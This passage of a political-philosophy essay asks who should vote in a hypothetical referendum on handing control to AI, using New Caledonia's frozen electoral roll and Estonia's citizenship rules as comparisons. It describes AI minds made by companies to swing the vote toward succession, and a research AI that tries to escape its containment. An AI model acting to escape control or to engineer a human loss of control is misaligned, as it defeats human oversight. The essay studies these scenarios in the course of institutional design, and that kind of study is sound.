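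A settler's ties grow with time, so a residence rule makes sense for settlers. Digital minds may not follow this pattern. The bookkeeper might have close ties to human society from its first day, because its makers trained it on human writing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that such a mind could understand our point of view better than we understand its own. But they also worry that artificial persons might never depend on humans as humans depend on one another, because artificial persons could live on electricity and computing power and might be much more powerful than we are. In that case, twenty years of residence would not show that they shared our fate.

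The last difference is in who benefits from the restriction. France agreed to restrict the vote in New Caledonia partly as redress to the Kanak, the people it had colonised. Whether that justification applies to a vote on AI succession depends on whether humanity's position is more like that of the Kanak or that of France.

### Humanity as the Kanak and as the colonial power

Like the Kanak, humans were here first, have no other home, and could become a minority because of decisions by powerful organisations that most of them do not control. The nickel boom raised New Caledonia's population by a fifth in about three years, and a company with enough computers might raise the world's population by the same proportion in much less time. If the new digital minds then voted for succession, humans might never regain control. On this comparison, a frozen roll leaves the decision to the people with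 the most to lose, as the independence parties wanted.

But humans would also hold most of the powers France held. They would write the voting rules and own the computers, much as France controlled the ports, and they would profit from the work of minds that had no political rights. Emma's makers keep her in a secure research centre, block her attempts to leave and deliberately limit her abilities. French officials made most Kanak wait more than a century for the vote, no doubt for reasons that seemed sensible to other French people.

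Electorates are also poor judges of whom to admit. In Bowman's collection, the political theorist Robert Goodin writes that shortly before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, a radical newspaper expressed hope that the people about to gain the vote would help others win it. After gaining the vote, middle-class people tended to defend institutions they had previously attacked. Human voters might similarly promise to admit digital minds after a first vote on succession, and then find reasons not to.

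Each comparison is partly right but goes wrong by putting all humans on one side. New Caledonia had at least three parties: the French state, which encouraged settlement; the Kanak, who already lived there; and the people who came or were brought. The companies that make digital minds are closest to the French state. Most humans are closer to the Kanak, and the bookkeeper resembles the indentured workers whose descendants the independence leaders called victims of history. A freeze could protect ordinary people from the companies, but the bookkeeper would bear much of the burden.

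Humanity's claim is also weaker than that of the Kanak in one respect. The Kanak had already become a minority under foreign rule when the two camps agreed to restrict the vote, while humans fear a loss that has not happened. Redressing a past wrong is usually a stronger reason to restrict someone's rights than preventing a possible one. But New Caledonia could vote on independence three times in just over three years, and humans who lost control to AI might not get a second vote, so precaution deserves more weight here than usual.

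### The legal conditions, one by one

The five conditions from court rulings on restricted electorates also give a mixed result. A roll frozen in 2020 does badly on the condition about real ties, because the bookkeeper came into existence in human society and has spent its whole life there. A human who was born in New Caledonia and had the centre of their interests there could join the referendum roll.

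The freeze comes closer to meeting the test of serving a single kind of decision, since the organisers would use the roll only for succession. But the UN Human Rights Committee accepted New Caledonia's restriction because the votes were part of a people's self-determination. For that reasoning to apply here, humans would have to count as a people choosing their own future, yet the vote would also decide the bookkeeper's future.

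A freeze that applies to a single vote is a short restriction, but only a "No" would leave room for another vote that could include digital minds. A digital mind that opposed succession could therefore lose its only chance to prevent it, while one that wanted succession might only have to wait.

The proportion of voters a freeze excludes is almost useless as a test of whether the freeze is unjust to digital minds. The referendum roll excluded about 17% of New Caledonia's registered voters in 2018. If five billion humans were on a world roll, one billion excluded digital minds would make up the same share of the combined total. But a company that wanted to discredit the freeze could make 19 billion more and raise the share to 80%. A court would have to set aside the minds made for that purpose before it could judge the exclusion of the rest.

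The legal ban on proxies does not yet protect digital minds, but Bostrom and Shulman's principle is a moral reason against a cutoff date that separates humans from machines. It is less strict than the American ban on racial voting rules because they allow practical reasons to override it. A defender of the freeze would therefore have to show that the danger was serious and that no narrower rule would prevent it.

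### Minds that would exist only after the vote

People born after a vote cannot take part in it, even if it shapes their whole lives. Few people would say the 2018 referendum was unjust because it gave no say to children born in 2030. Defenders of a freeze can make the same argument about digital minds that do not yet exist on voting day, but not about the bookkeeper, which will be two years old by then.

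Some theorists think that future people should have a say through representatives. Arrhenius considers letting proxies vote for them, as proxies can for living people who are unable to take part, and Bowman calls these representatives "guardian angels" in a preface. But *Future People, the All Affected Principle* argues that the all-affected principle doesn't require us to include people who live several generations after us, because we cannot affect them, apart from those covered by our ordinary concern for close descendants.

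A guardian angel representing future digital minds in a vote on succession would face an unusual problem, because the result would determine whether those minds ever existed. Arrhenius points out that policies affecting future generations also change how many people will exist and who they are. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit distinguishes choices in which the same people will exist whatever we do from choices that change who exists or how many. He thinks choices that change the number of people raise the hardest questions. AI succession could be such a choice, since a "Yes" might lead to trillions of minds that a "No" would prevent.

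The non-identity problem is that it is hard to say a choice harms someone who would not have existed without it. This applies to minds that only succession would create. If voters reject succession, those minds never exist, so the result wrongs none of them. If voters accept it and the new minds have good lives, they have little reason to complain that nobody represented them. Either way, none of them is worse off for having had no vote. The exception is a mind whose life would be miserable, which would have good reason to object to a "Yes". Voters should therefore at least ask what kind of lives the new minds would have.

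Giving votes to the angels of merely possible minds also has an extreme consequence. Suppose succession would cost each of eight billion humans 50 units of welfare and create a trillion minds with 10 units each. If votes were weighted by the welfare at stake, the angels would outvote the humans by 10 trillion to 400 billion, or 25 to 1. With enough new minds, the angels would win however much the humans lost. The main finding of Arrhenius's paper is that some versions of the all-affected principle, combined with guardian angels, lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare. Anyone who rejects that view has a reason not to count these votes. Parfit also discusses a principle that the existence of more people with worthwhile lives would not be better in itself. Under that principle, the angels would have no gain to vote for.

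The interests of humans and digital minds may conflict less than a yes-or-no ballot suggests. Bostrom and Shulman imagine giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds with a vast capacity for welfare and the remaining 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would get nearly everything they wanted, and Bostrom and Shulman think humans might still get more than 90% of what they wanted, because digital minds could make the world so rich. If that is even roughly right, the organisers could do more for future minds by offering a compromise on the ballot than by finding someone to vote on their behalf.

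### Minds made to win the vote

A mind designed to favour succession exists on voting day, and the result affects it as much as anyone else. The usual reply is that its vote would not express its own will. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* discusses an extreme case from earlier work by Schwitzgebel and Garza. Sun Probe is an intelligent scientific instrument designed to want to plunge into the Sun. It knows it was designed this way, is glad of it, and believes the mission expresses its own deepest values. A mind designed to support succession might be just as sincere.

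Designed values alone can't disqualify a voter. Parents and schools shape children's values, and Bostrom and Shulman think giving an AI specific motivations is not generally wrong. Developers shape the values of every AI they train, including those trained to support human control, so disqualifying minds for having designed values would bar every digital mind from voting.

A better test is whether the mind has had a chance to reflect on its values and change them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* argues that makers should allow this. A copy made a week before the vote has hardly had that chance. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give a related reason to discount such a copy. People exercise the two moral powers over a complete life, so a system that ran for only a few minutes might be able to feel, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. These reasons apply equally to copies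 made to vote "No", so they are fairer than excluding minds for their opinions. They would not stop a maker who was confident of what its minds would conclude and could let them reflect for ten years.

### Minds already at work on voting day

Most of the replies do not apply to the bookkeeper, because it already exists, its existence doesn't depend on the result, and nobody designed it to take a side. The best remaining argument for excluding it is that officials may not be able to distinguish it from a mind made to win the vote. A company could create a million bookkeepers in 2043, give them all honest work, and also give them a slight preference for succession that no inspector would notice.

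Officials in New Caledonia had the same difficulty judging settlers' motives, and a fixed date meant they did not have to. But the people it excluded could still vote in other elections and had other places to live. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* also warns that many atrocities have been committed against outsiders in the name of insiders' interests, so claims that a group must suffer for the greater good deserve suspicion. Losing one vote is far from an atrocity, but suspicion is still warranted because the people who assessed the danger would also be the ones who kept the vote.

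The exclusion would therefore wrong the bookkeeper, even if the danger of voter creation justified it. Human voters would still owe it consideration. *Who Should Decide* argues that people who make political decisions should generally take account of everyone affected, including those with no right to decide. A conscientious voter would ask what succession would mean for the bookkeeper before choosing, but because the ballot is secret, the bookkeeper could not know whether anyone had done so.

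## Rules between a frozen roll and an open one

A frozen roll excludes both the honest bookkeeper and the copy made last week to win the vote, while an open roll, which includes every mind that exists on polling day, admits both. Several rules in between might do better, though each can still let someone buy the result or exclude minds with a real stake in it.

Suppose 1,000 humans vote on AI succession, 520 against and 480 in favour. A company makes 200 copies of a digital mind design that supports succession, and all 200 would vote "Yes". Succession loses 520–480 on a frozen roll that excludes the copies, but an open roll lets the company change the result to a 680–520 win by creating voters.

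Now suppose that several firms made the 200 minds over the past twenty years for ordinary work, with no thought of a vote, and that 130 of them favour succession and 70 oppose it. An open roll again produces a "Yes", by 610–590, but this time nobody bought it. A frozen roll produces the same 520–480 "No" as before and excludes 200 minds that did nothing wrong. Because "No" leads by 40 among humans, the new minds reverse the result whenever more than 120 of them support succession, whatever their reasons. We therefore can't tell from the totals alone whether anyone bought the vote.

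### A waiting period after creation

Under a ten-year waiting period, a digital mind would join the roll ten years after its creation. This is a sliding roll like the one France proposed for New Caledonia in 2024, but based on time since creation instead of length of residence. The voting age already imposes a similar wait on humans. *Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked how democracy could work among "ems", human minds that run as software and that anyone can copy. One reply pointed out that parents may teach children their values, but the children can't vote for 18 years.

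If the company made its copies last month, they would miss the vote, and succession would lose 520–480. If it had made them ten years earlier, succession would win 680–520. But the company wouldn't need to plan that far ahead. Bostrom and Shulman note that electronic interventions could directly reprogram a digital mind's goals, so the company could buy 200 old accounting minds and rewrite their opinions in the final week. To guard against harmful changes of this kind, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of the mind review each change and decide whether to veto it. Election officials could refuse a vote to any mind changed without such approval, but they would need a reliable record of every change.

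Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to measure the waiting period in calendar time or experienced time. If they chose experienced time, a mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain would finish a ten-year wait in less than four days, so a company could create new voters and have them on the roll within a week.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky use a prison sentence to illustrate the same problem. If a court sends a fast upload to prison for four years, the term could mean four calendar years, which the upload might experience as thousands, or four experienced years, which might pass in a couple of days. They propose, without arguing for it, that when the length of an experience matters in itself, the experienced length is what counts.

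That principle doesn't settle the matter for voting, because a waiting period has several purposes. It gives copies time to reflect and drift apart, which depends on experienced time. It also delays any benefit from creating voters and lets a new mind build ties with the slower humans around it, which depends on calendar time. The safest rule would require ten years of both. It would also exclude minds that a company ran at a hundredth of normal speed to save money, since they would experience only about five weeks in ten calendar years.

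Such a long wait would deny many honest minds a vote. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure could lead firms to erase obsolete minds very often and replace them with newer ones. If minds ran for three years, none would last long enough to vote. Suppose instead that half of the 200 varied minds have completed the wait and vote 65–35 in favour. Succession then loses 555–545 because the other hundred cannot vote.

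Waiting might not prepare digital minds to vote either. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Emma's owner won't let her form political views, so ten more years would hardly help a mind like hers. Other minds might be ready immediately. In The Boston Globe's *robots need civil rights too* (2017), Ryan Calo, the law professor who came up with the "Copy or Vote Paradox", asks whether a robot with adult-level consciousness from birth would have to wait 35 years to run for US president.

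Fast minds probably should not get extra votes as well as a shorter wait. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* asked whether an em running at ten times normal speed should have ten times the voting power, since a four-year government would last forty years for it. Another answered that if ems can buy speed, this would give the rich more power, which seems right. With votes weighted by speed, one mind in the example running a thousand times faster would have as many votes as all the humans together.

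### One vote shared among a creator and its copies

A commenter in *Ideas wanted* set out a simple general form of Shulman and Bostrom's proposal that creators share their voting power with their duplicates. Everyone who now has a vote keeps it, and anyone who makes a copy divides that vote with the copy. The total never grows, so copying can't change a result unless somebody also changes their mind. If one of the 480 human supporters uploaded herself and made 200 copies, she and the copies would have 1/201 of a vote each, and the result would still be 520–480. If the company's original design has one vote of its own, its 200 copies share that vote, and succession loses 520–481.

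If copies of a voter shared one vote, officials wouldn't have to decide how many persons the group contains. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that this question has a clear answer for a system that can split into equivalent copies and merge again, and they ask how many votes such a system should have in a fair election. With a shared vote, splitting and merging wouldn't change the number of votes as long as every part came from the same voter. Mergers between unrelated voters would need a separate rule, or a rich mind could collect votes by absorbing poorer minds.

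The rule is hard on the copies if, as Bostrom and Shulman think, two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. On that view, 200 copies have 200 times as much at stake as a single mind but only one vote between them. But they also suggest that closely related copies might have collective rights and responsibilities, because such copies can be more alike than a person and her younger self. A collective vote seems fair for copies that are an hour old, but much less fair for copies that have spent twenty years in different jobs and no longer agree.

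At some point, then, a copy should count as a separate voter, but it is hard to say when. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* thought that requiring copies to differ by a certain percentage would be too easy to hack. The company could give each copy its own accent, hobbies and taste in music while leaving its opinion on succession unchanged. If officials required copies to differ in their politics, they would be helping to decide how the new voters vote. Another commenter objected that this is not very different from the government setting the policy itself. Separate histories may be a better test. Two copies could count as two voters once they had lived apart for ten years without exchanging memories, though this brings back the waiting period and both of its clocks.

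New designs leave a bigger gap. Suppose the company trains 200 minds from different starting points and makes each one favor succession. None is a copy, so each has a full vote, and succession wins 680–520. Lawmakers could make designers share their own votes with what they design, but a company has no vote to share, and human parents don't give up part of theirs for each child. The same gap helps the 200 varied minds, who also get full votes because they aren't copies. The result is then 610–590, as on an open roll.

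### Lower weight for minds that resemble one another

Similarity weighting would apply to new designs as well as copies. Officials would give every pair of digital minds a score from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for identical. They would then divide each mind's vote by the sum of its scores, including a score of 1 for its likeness to itself. If n minds all resemble one another to the same degree s, their combined number of votes is

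n / (1 + (n − 1)s).

| Similarity between any two minds (s) | Votes for 200 minds | Limit for any number of minds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 40.2 | 50 |
| 0 | 200 | None |

For any s above zero, the total cannot exceed 1/s, however many minds the company makes. To overcome the human lead of 40, the company would need minds with a similarity below 0.025, so it would have to spend its money on making them more varied instead of more numerous. Officials also wouldn't have to decide when a copy becomes a separate voter, because its weight would rise gradually as it changed.

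The rule's effect then depends on what the scores measure. If they measure traits unrelated to politics, the company can get around the rule by varying those traits at random. If they measure political opinions, the rule penalises voters for agreeing with one another, as members of a political movement do. Humans would not accept such a rule for themselves. Identical twins each have a full vote, and so do two lifelong members of the same party.

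The 200 varied minds might also score fairly high on similarity for an innocent reason, if their makers had trained them all on the same human writing. At a similarity of 0.1, each would have about a twentieth of a vote because of how others had built it. Together they would have 9.6 votes, about six in favour and three against, and succession would lose 523–486.

Scoring also requires looking inside minds. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a liberal state should not examine its citizens' inner lives to decide their standing, and that such a test insults even those who pass it. They object to sentience tests, but similarity scores could be more intrusive because officials would have to update them before every vote. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector that could search a private computer, report any crime and then discard its memories of the search. Such an inspector could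 keep a mind's contents private, but the mind would still have to submit to the search.

One commenter in *Ideas wanted* would replace elections for leaders with a representative built from memories that every conscious being contributes. Duplicate memories would be merged, so a mind that copied itself a thousand times would add almost nothing. This is an ingenious way to avoid counting individuals, but whoever decided which memories were duplicates would have as much power as whoever set the similarity scores.

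### Separate majorities

Succession could instead require separate majorities among humans and digital minds. Humans rejected succession 520–480, so the company's 200 copies, or any larger number, couldn't win the vote under this rule.

Under this rule, new minds can't overturn a human "No", but they can still overturn a human "Yes". Suppose humans had voted 520–480 for succession and the 200 varied minds had voted 130–70 for it. A rival company could defeat succession by adding 61 minds that opposed it, making the digital vote 131–130 against. A "No" produced this way is less dangerous than a "Yes" because people can vote again, although the rival could do the same thing next time. Vote-sharing among the digital minds would make this harder.

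Requiring separate majorities gives the varied minds a veto but not an equal vote. Their 130–70 vote in favour has no effect when humans vote "No", even though supporters outnumber opponents by 610 to 590 overall. The veto would matter a great deal to minds that feared succession. If humans voted "Yes" by 520–480 and the digital minds voted "No" by 130–70, succession would fail, whereas on a frozen roll it would pass. But the company could then secure a digital "Yes" by adding 61 minds in favour, which would make the digital vote 131–130 for succession. Minds that wanted to change their situation would gain much less from a veto. Chauchat objected on similar grounds to the approvals required under the Bougival accord.

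Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and artificial persons would share one constitution or deal with each other more as separate peoples do, and whether a human could opt in to the other group's constitution. They leave both questions open, but the answers could decide a close vote. If 41 of the 520 humans who oppose succession uploaded themselves and moved to the digital side, the remaining humans would favour it by 480 to 479. The company could offer free uploading to people it expected to vote "No". Counting uploads with the group they started in would prevent this.

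### Limits on creation before a vote

A government could also leave the roll open and restrict the making of new minds for some years before the vote. If the limit worked, the company's 200 voters would never exist and succession would lose 520–480. The varied minds already existed, so they would keep their votes and the result would be 610–590. In theory, this prevents the company from creating voters to swing the result without taking the vote away from existing minds.

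It also has some philosophical support. Bostrom's *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001) distinguishes actual beings from potential ones and holds that the interests of existing persons should guide the creation of new beings, so people ought not to create beings they expect to harm those interests. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs or issuing a fixed quota of permits.

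A bond would do little to protect a vote, since a company able to make 200 minds could probably afford to support them until polling day. A quota would have to be smaller than the lead among human voters, which nobody knows in advance. In the example, 40 extra supporters produce a tie and 41 a "Yes". A complete ban for a fixed period avoids having to guess the lead. It would have to start without warning, for the same reason that a cut-off date must already have passed when officials announce it.

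Enforcement would be very difficult. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think a population of AIs could double in minutes or hours if it had the hardware. One hidden mind that doubled every hour would become more than 200 within eight hours. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* compared licences for copying minds with copyright and predicted either a huge majority of unlicensed copies without votes or a brutally repressed illegal underworld. After a breach, officials would have to choose between giving the vote to the illegal minds, which would reward their maker, and denying it to minds that had committed no crime.

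Punishment might not deter the makers either. Another commenter proposed that an illegal copy should take over its maker's property and legal rights. Someone replied that an em has no reason to care more about the original than about the copy, so the em that made the copy would lose nothing it valued. Bostrom and Shulman see a related problem with minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, and think the law might have to target the group's goals or the minds' creators instead. Punishment should work better against companies, which have money to lose.

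A narrower limit could control which minds people make instead of how many. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests minimum standards for the kinds of minds society allows. Bostrom and Shulman would prefer minds whose preferences don't conflict strongly with those of the existing population. This is sensible advice for avoiding wars, but before a referendum it would let the licensing office choose the voters, which the limit was supposed to stop the company from doing. If humans favoured succession by 520–480 and the office had licensed 200 minds that were all content with human rule, succession would lose 680–520. A limit before a vote should therefore restrict only the number of new minds, whatever their opinions.

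### A reversible decision first

The last device changes the question on the ballot. Humans on a frozen roll could first vote on something they could undo, such as letting AI systems run the courts for ten years while people kept the means to take back control. A later vote on a wider roll would decide whether to make any handover permanent.

If humans rejected the trial by 520–480, the varied minds would have had no say, but they would know when they could vote. On an open roll ten years later, they would carry succession by 610–590. But the company's copies would carry it by 680–520, so staging the decision would only delay the company from buying the result, and would give it ten years' notice. The second vote would still need one of the other rules.

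A "Yes" to the trial raises a harder problem because people might not be able to reverse it. Bostrom and Shulman warn especially against early changes that could mistakenly eliminate the will to reverse them. AI courts that became indispensable could eliminate that will even if everyone kept to the agreement. Some parts of succession, most obviously replacing humanity, can't have a trial at all.

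The excluded minds would also need reason to believe the second vote would take place. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement between parties who distrust each other. Humans and digital minds could build one together, but that would fail if either side could hide a flaw from the other.

### Comparing the two errors

| Rule | 200 copies, all in favour | 200 varied minds, 130–70 in favour | Way to buy the result with new minds |
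|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen roll | No, 520–480 | No, 520–480 | None |
| Open roll | Yes, 680–520 | Yes, 610–590 | Make more minds |
| Ten-year wait | No, 520–480 | No, 555–545, if half qualify | Start ten years early |
| Shared vote | No, 520–481 | Yes, 610–590 | Use new designs |
| Similarity weighting | No, 520–481 | No, 523–486, at a similarity of 0.1 | Add irrelevant variety |
| Separate majorities | No | No | Outvote the existing digital minds, if humans say "Yes" |
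| Limit on creation | No, 520–480 | Yes, 610–590 | Make minds secretly |
| Reversible decision, then an open roll | No, then Yes | No, then Yes | Wait for the second vote |

Vote-sharing and a limit on creation do best in the example, since both defeat the copies and count the varied minds in full. They also work well together, because hidden copies would gain nothing if they had to share a vote, and 200 new designs would probably take longer to make than 200 copies, giving inspectors more time to find them. A company that prepared varied designs years in advance could still get around both rules.

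Apart from a full freeze, only separate majorities reliably stop such a company from overturning a human "No", although the company could still outvote digital minds that opposed succession. This protection matters most when a "Yes" would be permanent, because nobody could reverse one that the company had bought, while a later vote could correct a "No" that ignored digital minds. There is therefore a reasonable case for requiring separate majorities for permanent steps and using the milder combination of vote-sharing and a creation limit for reversible ones. The case is weaker for a fast digital mind, which might experience a ten-year wait for the next vote as ten thousand years.

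## Who has the authority to fix the roll and to reopen it

Someone has to choose the rule, whether it is a frozen roll, a shared vote or separate majorities. If the choice is put to a vote, somebody must first decide who can take part. Suppose an island has 600 long-settled residents and 500 newcomers, and that all the newcomers and 120 of the settled residents want to let the newcomers vote. The newcomers win by 620 to 480 if everyone votes on the question, but lose by 480 to 120 if only the settled residents do. Another vote to choose between those two electorates would again require someone to decide who can take part.

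The political theorist Frederick Whelan accepted in 1983 that this regress has no democratic solution. He traced the results of even impeccable voting to "previous and inescapably undemocratic decisions" about who belongs, in a passage that Robert Goodin quotes in Bowman's collection. Goodin finds this unsatisfactory because it casts doubt on everything a democracy later decides. He would base membership on the principle of whose interests a decision affects. That removes the need for a vote on membership, but someone still has to choose the principle and apply it.

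Baum finds the same circularity in AI systems meant to follow a society's combined values. The designers can't consult those values to decide whose values count, because the combined values depend on that choice. The people who have to choose the society's members are also well placed to rig the system by counting only their allies.

In practice, people have stopped the regress by relying on an authority that already existed.

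### The votes of 1988 and 1998

In New Caledonia, the French electorate had the authority to fix the roll. According to Metzdorf, the two camps agreed in June 1988 that the "populations concerned" by the territory's future were the New Caledonians who could vote in a coming national referendum, and their descendants as they came of age. The referendum took place on 6 November 1988, and the rules for the 1998 vote counted residence from that date.

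All of France voted on the settlement. "Yes" won 80% of the vote, but turnout was 36.9%, so only 26% of registered voters approved it. About one in 430 registered voters was in New Caledonia, where "Yes" won 57%. Under the all-affected principle this was a very odd electorate, since nearly everyone in it lived on the other side of the world and had little at stake.

The independence leader Jean-Marie Tjibaou wanted the whole nation to approve the agreement by referendum so that no later government could undo it. French governments had granted New Caledonia autonomy in the 1950s and then taken much of it back. In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, an opposing deputy objected to a ten-year residence rule with a single starting date, and warned that adoption by referendum would make it very hard to reverse.

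The settlement was easier to change than either camp expected, provided both agreed. French voters had approved holding a vote on independence in 1998, but the two camps came to fear a referendum that would settle everything at once, and negotiated the Nouméa Accord instead. Parliament then amended the constitution so that the people entitled to vote on independence that year could vote on the Accord.

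On 8 November 1998 voters approved the Accord, including its rules for the later rolls, by 55,400 votes to 21,697, or 72%. Even if all 8,868 people on the annex table, who were excluded from the vote, had voted "No", it would still have passed by almost 25,000 votes.

The voters of 1998 approved the later rolls. French voters had approved in 1988 who could vote in 1998, and French law had defined who counted as a French voter. The authority for the rolls ultimately came from France, whose right to govern the territory was in dispute. The arrangement held because both camps had signed the agreements.

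French law has carried less weight without local agreement. Parliament froze the provincial roll in 2007 without a local vote and, Metzdorf complains, without local consensus. In 2024 it tried to reopen the roll over the independence parties' objections, and failed. Anyone who accepts parliament's authority to close the roll without the loyalists' consent has trouble explaining why it needed the independence parties' consent to reopen it. Metzdorf has trouble explaining why parliament needed consensus to close the roll but not to reopen it. Independence supporters are consistent only if their reading of the 1998 Accord is right.

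### Estonia and the citizens of 1940

Estonia stopped the regress by going back to an older electorate. The Soviet Union annexed the country in 1940, and settlers from other Soviet republics helped raise the non-Estonian share of the population from about 10% to 38.5% by 1989. After independence in 1991, lawmakers limited automatic citizenship to people who had been citizens before the Soviet takeover in June 1940 and their descendants (Järve and Poleshchuk, *Report on Citizenship Law*, 2019). This was in effect a frozen roll, extended by descent and used to define a whole citizenry. About 80,000 non-Estonians qualified, while ethnic Estonians who had settled there after 1940 did not, so the cutoff did not follow ethnicity exactly.

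Estonia's independence referendum of March 1991 had 1,144,309 eligible voters. By the constitutional referendum of June 1992, Järve and Poleshchuk report, the number had fallen to 689,319. (The published results give a slightly smaller electorate, 669,080.) Independence had received 737,964 votes in 1991, more than the entire electorate of 1992, so tens of thousands of people who voted for an independent Estonia must have been unable to vote on its constitution.

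Estonia's 1992 constitutional referendum included a second question on whether people who had applied for citizenship by 5 June could vote in the coming elections. Citizens approved the constitution with 92% of the vote but refused the applicants, by 236,819 votes to 205,980. "Yes" votes from 7% of the excluded adults would have overturned that 30,839-vote lead. In New Caledonia in 1998, by contrast, the excluded voters could not have changed the decision that excluded them.

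Estonia's leaders, accused of picking their own voters, replied that they had not picked anyone. They argued that the occupation had been illegal, so the old state had never lawfully ended and its citizens were still its citizens. This is a serious argument, and it resembles the Kanak case against settlers whom a colonial power had encouraged. But many of the settlers in Estonia had lived there for decades. Järve and Poleshchuk quote the lawyer Rein Müllerson, who thought that restoring a state after fifty years was "often more a legal fiction than a reality".

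Helsinki Watch, a human rights organisation, preferred the "zero option" of giving citizenship to all permanent residents at independence, but it found no systematic, serious human rights abuses over citizenship when it sent a mission in August 1993.

The parliament elected in September 1992 was entirely ethnic Estonian. *Russians in Estonia* (1992), a report by the US government's Helsinki Commission, puts the share of residents excluded from that election at about 40%, which matches the fall in the number of eligible adults. The excluded residents could still vote in local elections, and could become citizens by meeting a residence requirement and passing a language test.

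By September 2019, 162,824 people had become citizens in this way. Others took Russian citizenship or left. At the start of 2026, 4.3% of residents still had no settled citizenship, according to Statistics Estonia's *1,360,745 people*. Lack of interest only partly explains this, since 65% of stateless people in a survey reported in ERR News' *Study* wanted Estonian citizenship.

In 2025 parliament also took away the local vote. Citizens of countries outside the EU lost it that year, and stateless residents lost it from March 2026. International IDEA's *Parliament passes amendments restricting right to vote in local elections* (2025) attributes the change to security concerns, with debate centred on citizens of Russia and Belarus. Kohtla-Järve, a city where non-EU citizens and stateless residents made up 48% of permanent residents, challenged the amendment and lost. The Supreme Court of Estonia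 (2025) reasoned that a city council could defend only its own constitutional guarantees, not the rights of individuals. It was also reassured by the strict procedure for amending the constitution, which presumes broad political support, and by the final vote of 93 to 7. But the people losing the local vote could not vote for that parliament, so the 93 votes are weak evidence that they were treated fairly.

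The rules for children have instead become less strict. *Estonia Opens a Path to Citizenship* (Teige, 2026) reported in November that parliament had voted 60 to 15 to ease access to citizenship for children born in Estonia to stateless parents. As in New Caledonia, people born after the date were easier to admit than people who had moved there.

Existing voters sometimes agree to share the vote. Latvia had restricted citizenship much as Estonia had, and in June 1998 its parliament made naturalisation easier. Opponents forced a referendum that October, and 54% of voters chose to keep the change. Latvian voters were protecting a change that parliament had already made, whereas Estonian voters were asked to make one. Two votes can't show how much that difference mattered, but the difference is a reason to make reopening the roll the default.

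### What laws on AI personhood cover

Some American states have already begun deciding the legal status of digital minds in advance. An Idaho law of 2022 rules out personhood for artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". A Utah law of 2024 forbids governmental bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, plants, land and the weather, among other things. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, proposed declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying, owning property or running companies.

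The Idaho and Utah laws don't mention voting, and there was little need for them to, because both states already restrict the vote to adult citizens. Legal personhood alone wouldn't give digital minds the vote anyway, since companies are legal persons and can't vote.

These laws could matter more when someone asks to reopen a roll. In general, only a legal person can bring a case in its own name, so a digital mind in Idaho or Utah could not ask a court to reconsider its exclusion. Neither law has an expiry date or a test that an AI could pass to become exempt. A later legislature could repeal them by an ordinary majority, but only human citizens would elect that legislature.

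### Humans as judges in their own cause

If humans froze the roll for a vote on AI succession, they would be deciding who may vote on whether humans keep control of the future. People normally distrust a judge who stands to gain from the verdict, and Estonia in 1992 is an example of the reason for that distrust.

The best reply is that someone must decide before digital minds exist, and they cannot send delegates to a conference in 2030 if nobody has made them yet. Waiting wouldn't be neutral, because existing law would exclude digital minds by default, and once the first ones arrived, the companies that owned them could lobby over who got the vote. Deciding early also means deciding before anyone knows which side digital minds would favour. Some of the humans involved might later become uploads, which would give them a personal interest in fair terms.

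I think this reply justifies making a first decision, but not making it permanent. A trustee can manage money for an unborn child because the child can't, but that reason no longer applies once she grows up. Estonia's lawmakers never had this reason, because the people they left out were already adults and had voted the year before. Humans freezing a roll today would have it only until a mind like the bookkeeper of 2043 existed.

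A world vote would also have no authority comparable to France in 1988, which both sides were willing to use and which could bind later governments. States could freeze the roll by treaty, as they did for the Saar, but every government that signed would represent humans. Digital minds would have to rely on whatever terms for reopening it the humans had written.

### Terms for reopening

An expiry date is the simplest term. If a treaty signed in 2030 froze the roll until 2050, its drafters would have to specify what replaced the frozen roll, and separate majorities would be a safer default than an open roll. Governments that liked the frozen roll might also be tempted to hold the succession vote in December 2049. France's choice of date for the 2021 referendum did lasting damage even though nobody had changed the roll. The treaty should therefore require a review of the roll before any vote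 on a permanent step, and keep the expiry date as a backstop in case no such vote is called.

The review would need a test of moral status and of the ability to make political judgements. If the test required scientific consensus about consciousness, it might exclude digital minds forever. Drafters would also have to consider who could change the test. Estonia introduced harder naturalisation requirements in the mid-1990s, and the number of new citizens fell from 22,773 in 1996 to 8,124 in 1997. Examiners of digital minds might have a legitimate reason to make the test harder, because developers could train systems to pass it. One compromise would be to apply any harder version only to minds created after its introduction.

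An independent body should run the test, though choosing its members brings back the regress on a smaller scale. Political groups proposed members of New Caledonia's commission on doubtful voters, but digital minds couldn't propose anyone at first. The treaty could reserve seats for people appointed to argue on their behalf, then give those seats to digital minds once some had qualified.

The body would also need wider powers than the courts had in France and Estonia, where judges largely deferred to the constitution. An excluded mind, or a human acting for it, should be able to bring a case, and the body should be able to rule on whether the exclusion is still justified. One ruling could cover every copy of the same mind, so that a company couldn't overwhelm the body with claims from a million copies. The body's decisions should take effect without a further referendum. Otherwise, existing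 voters could still refuse digital minds under the treaty, as they could refuse the Estonian applicants.

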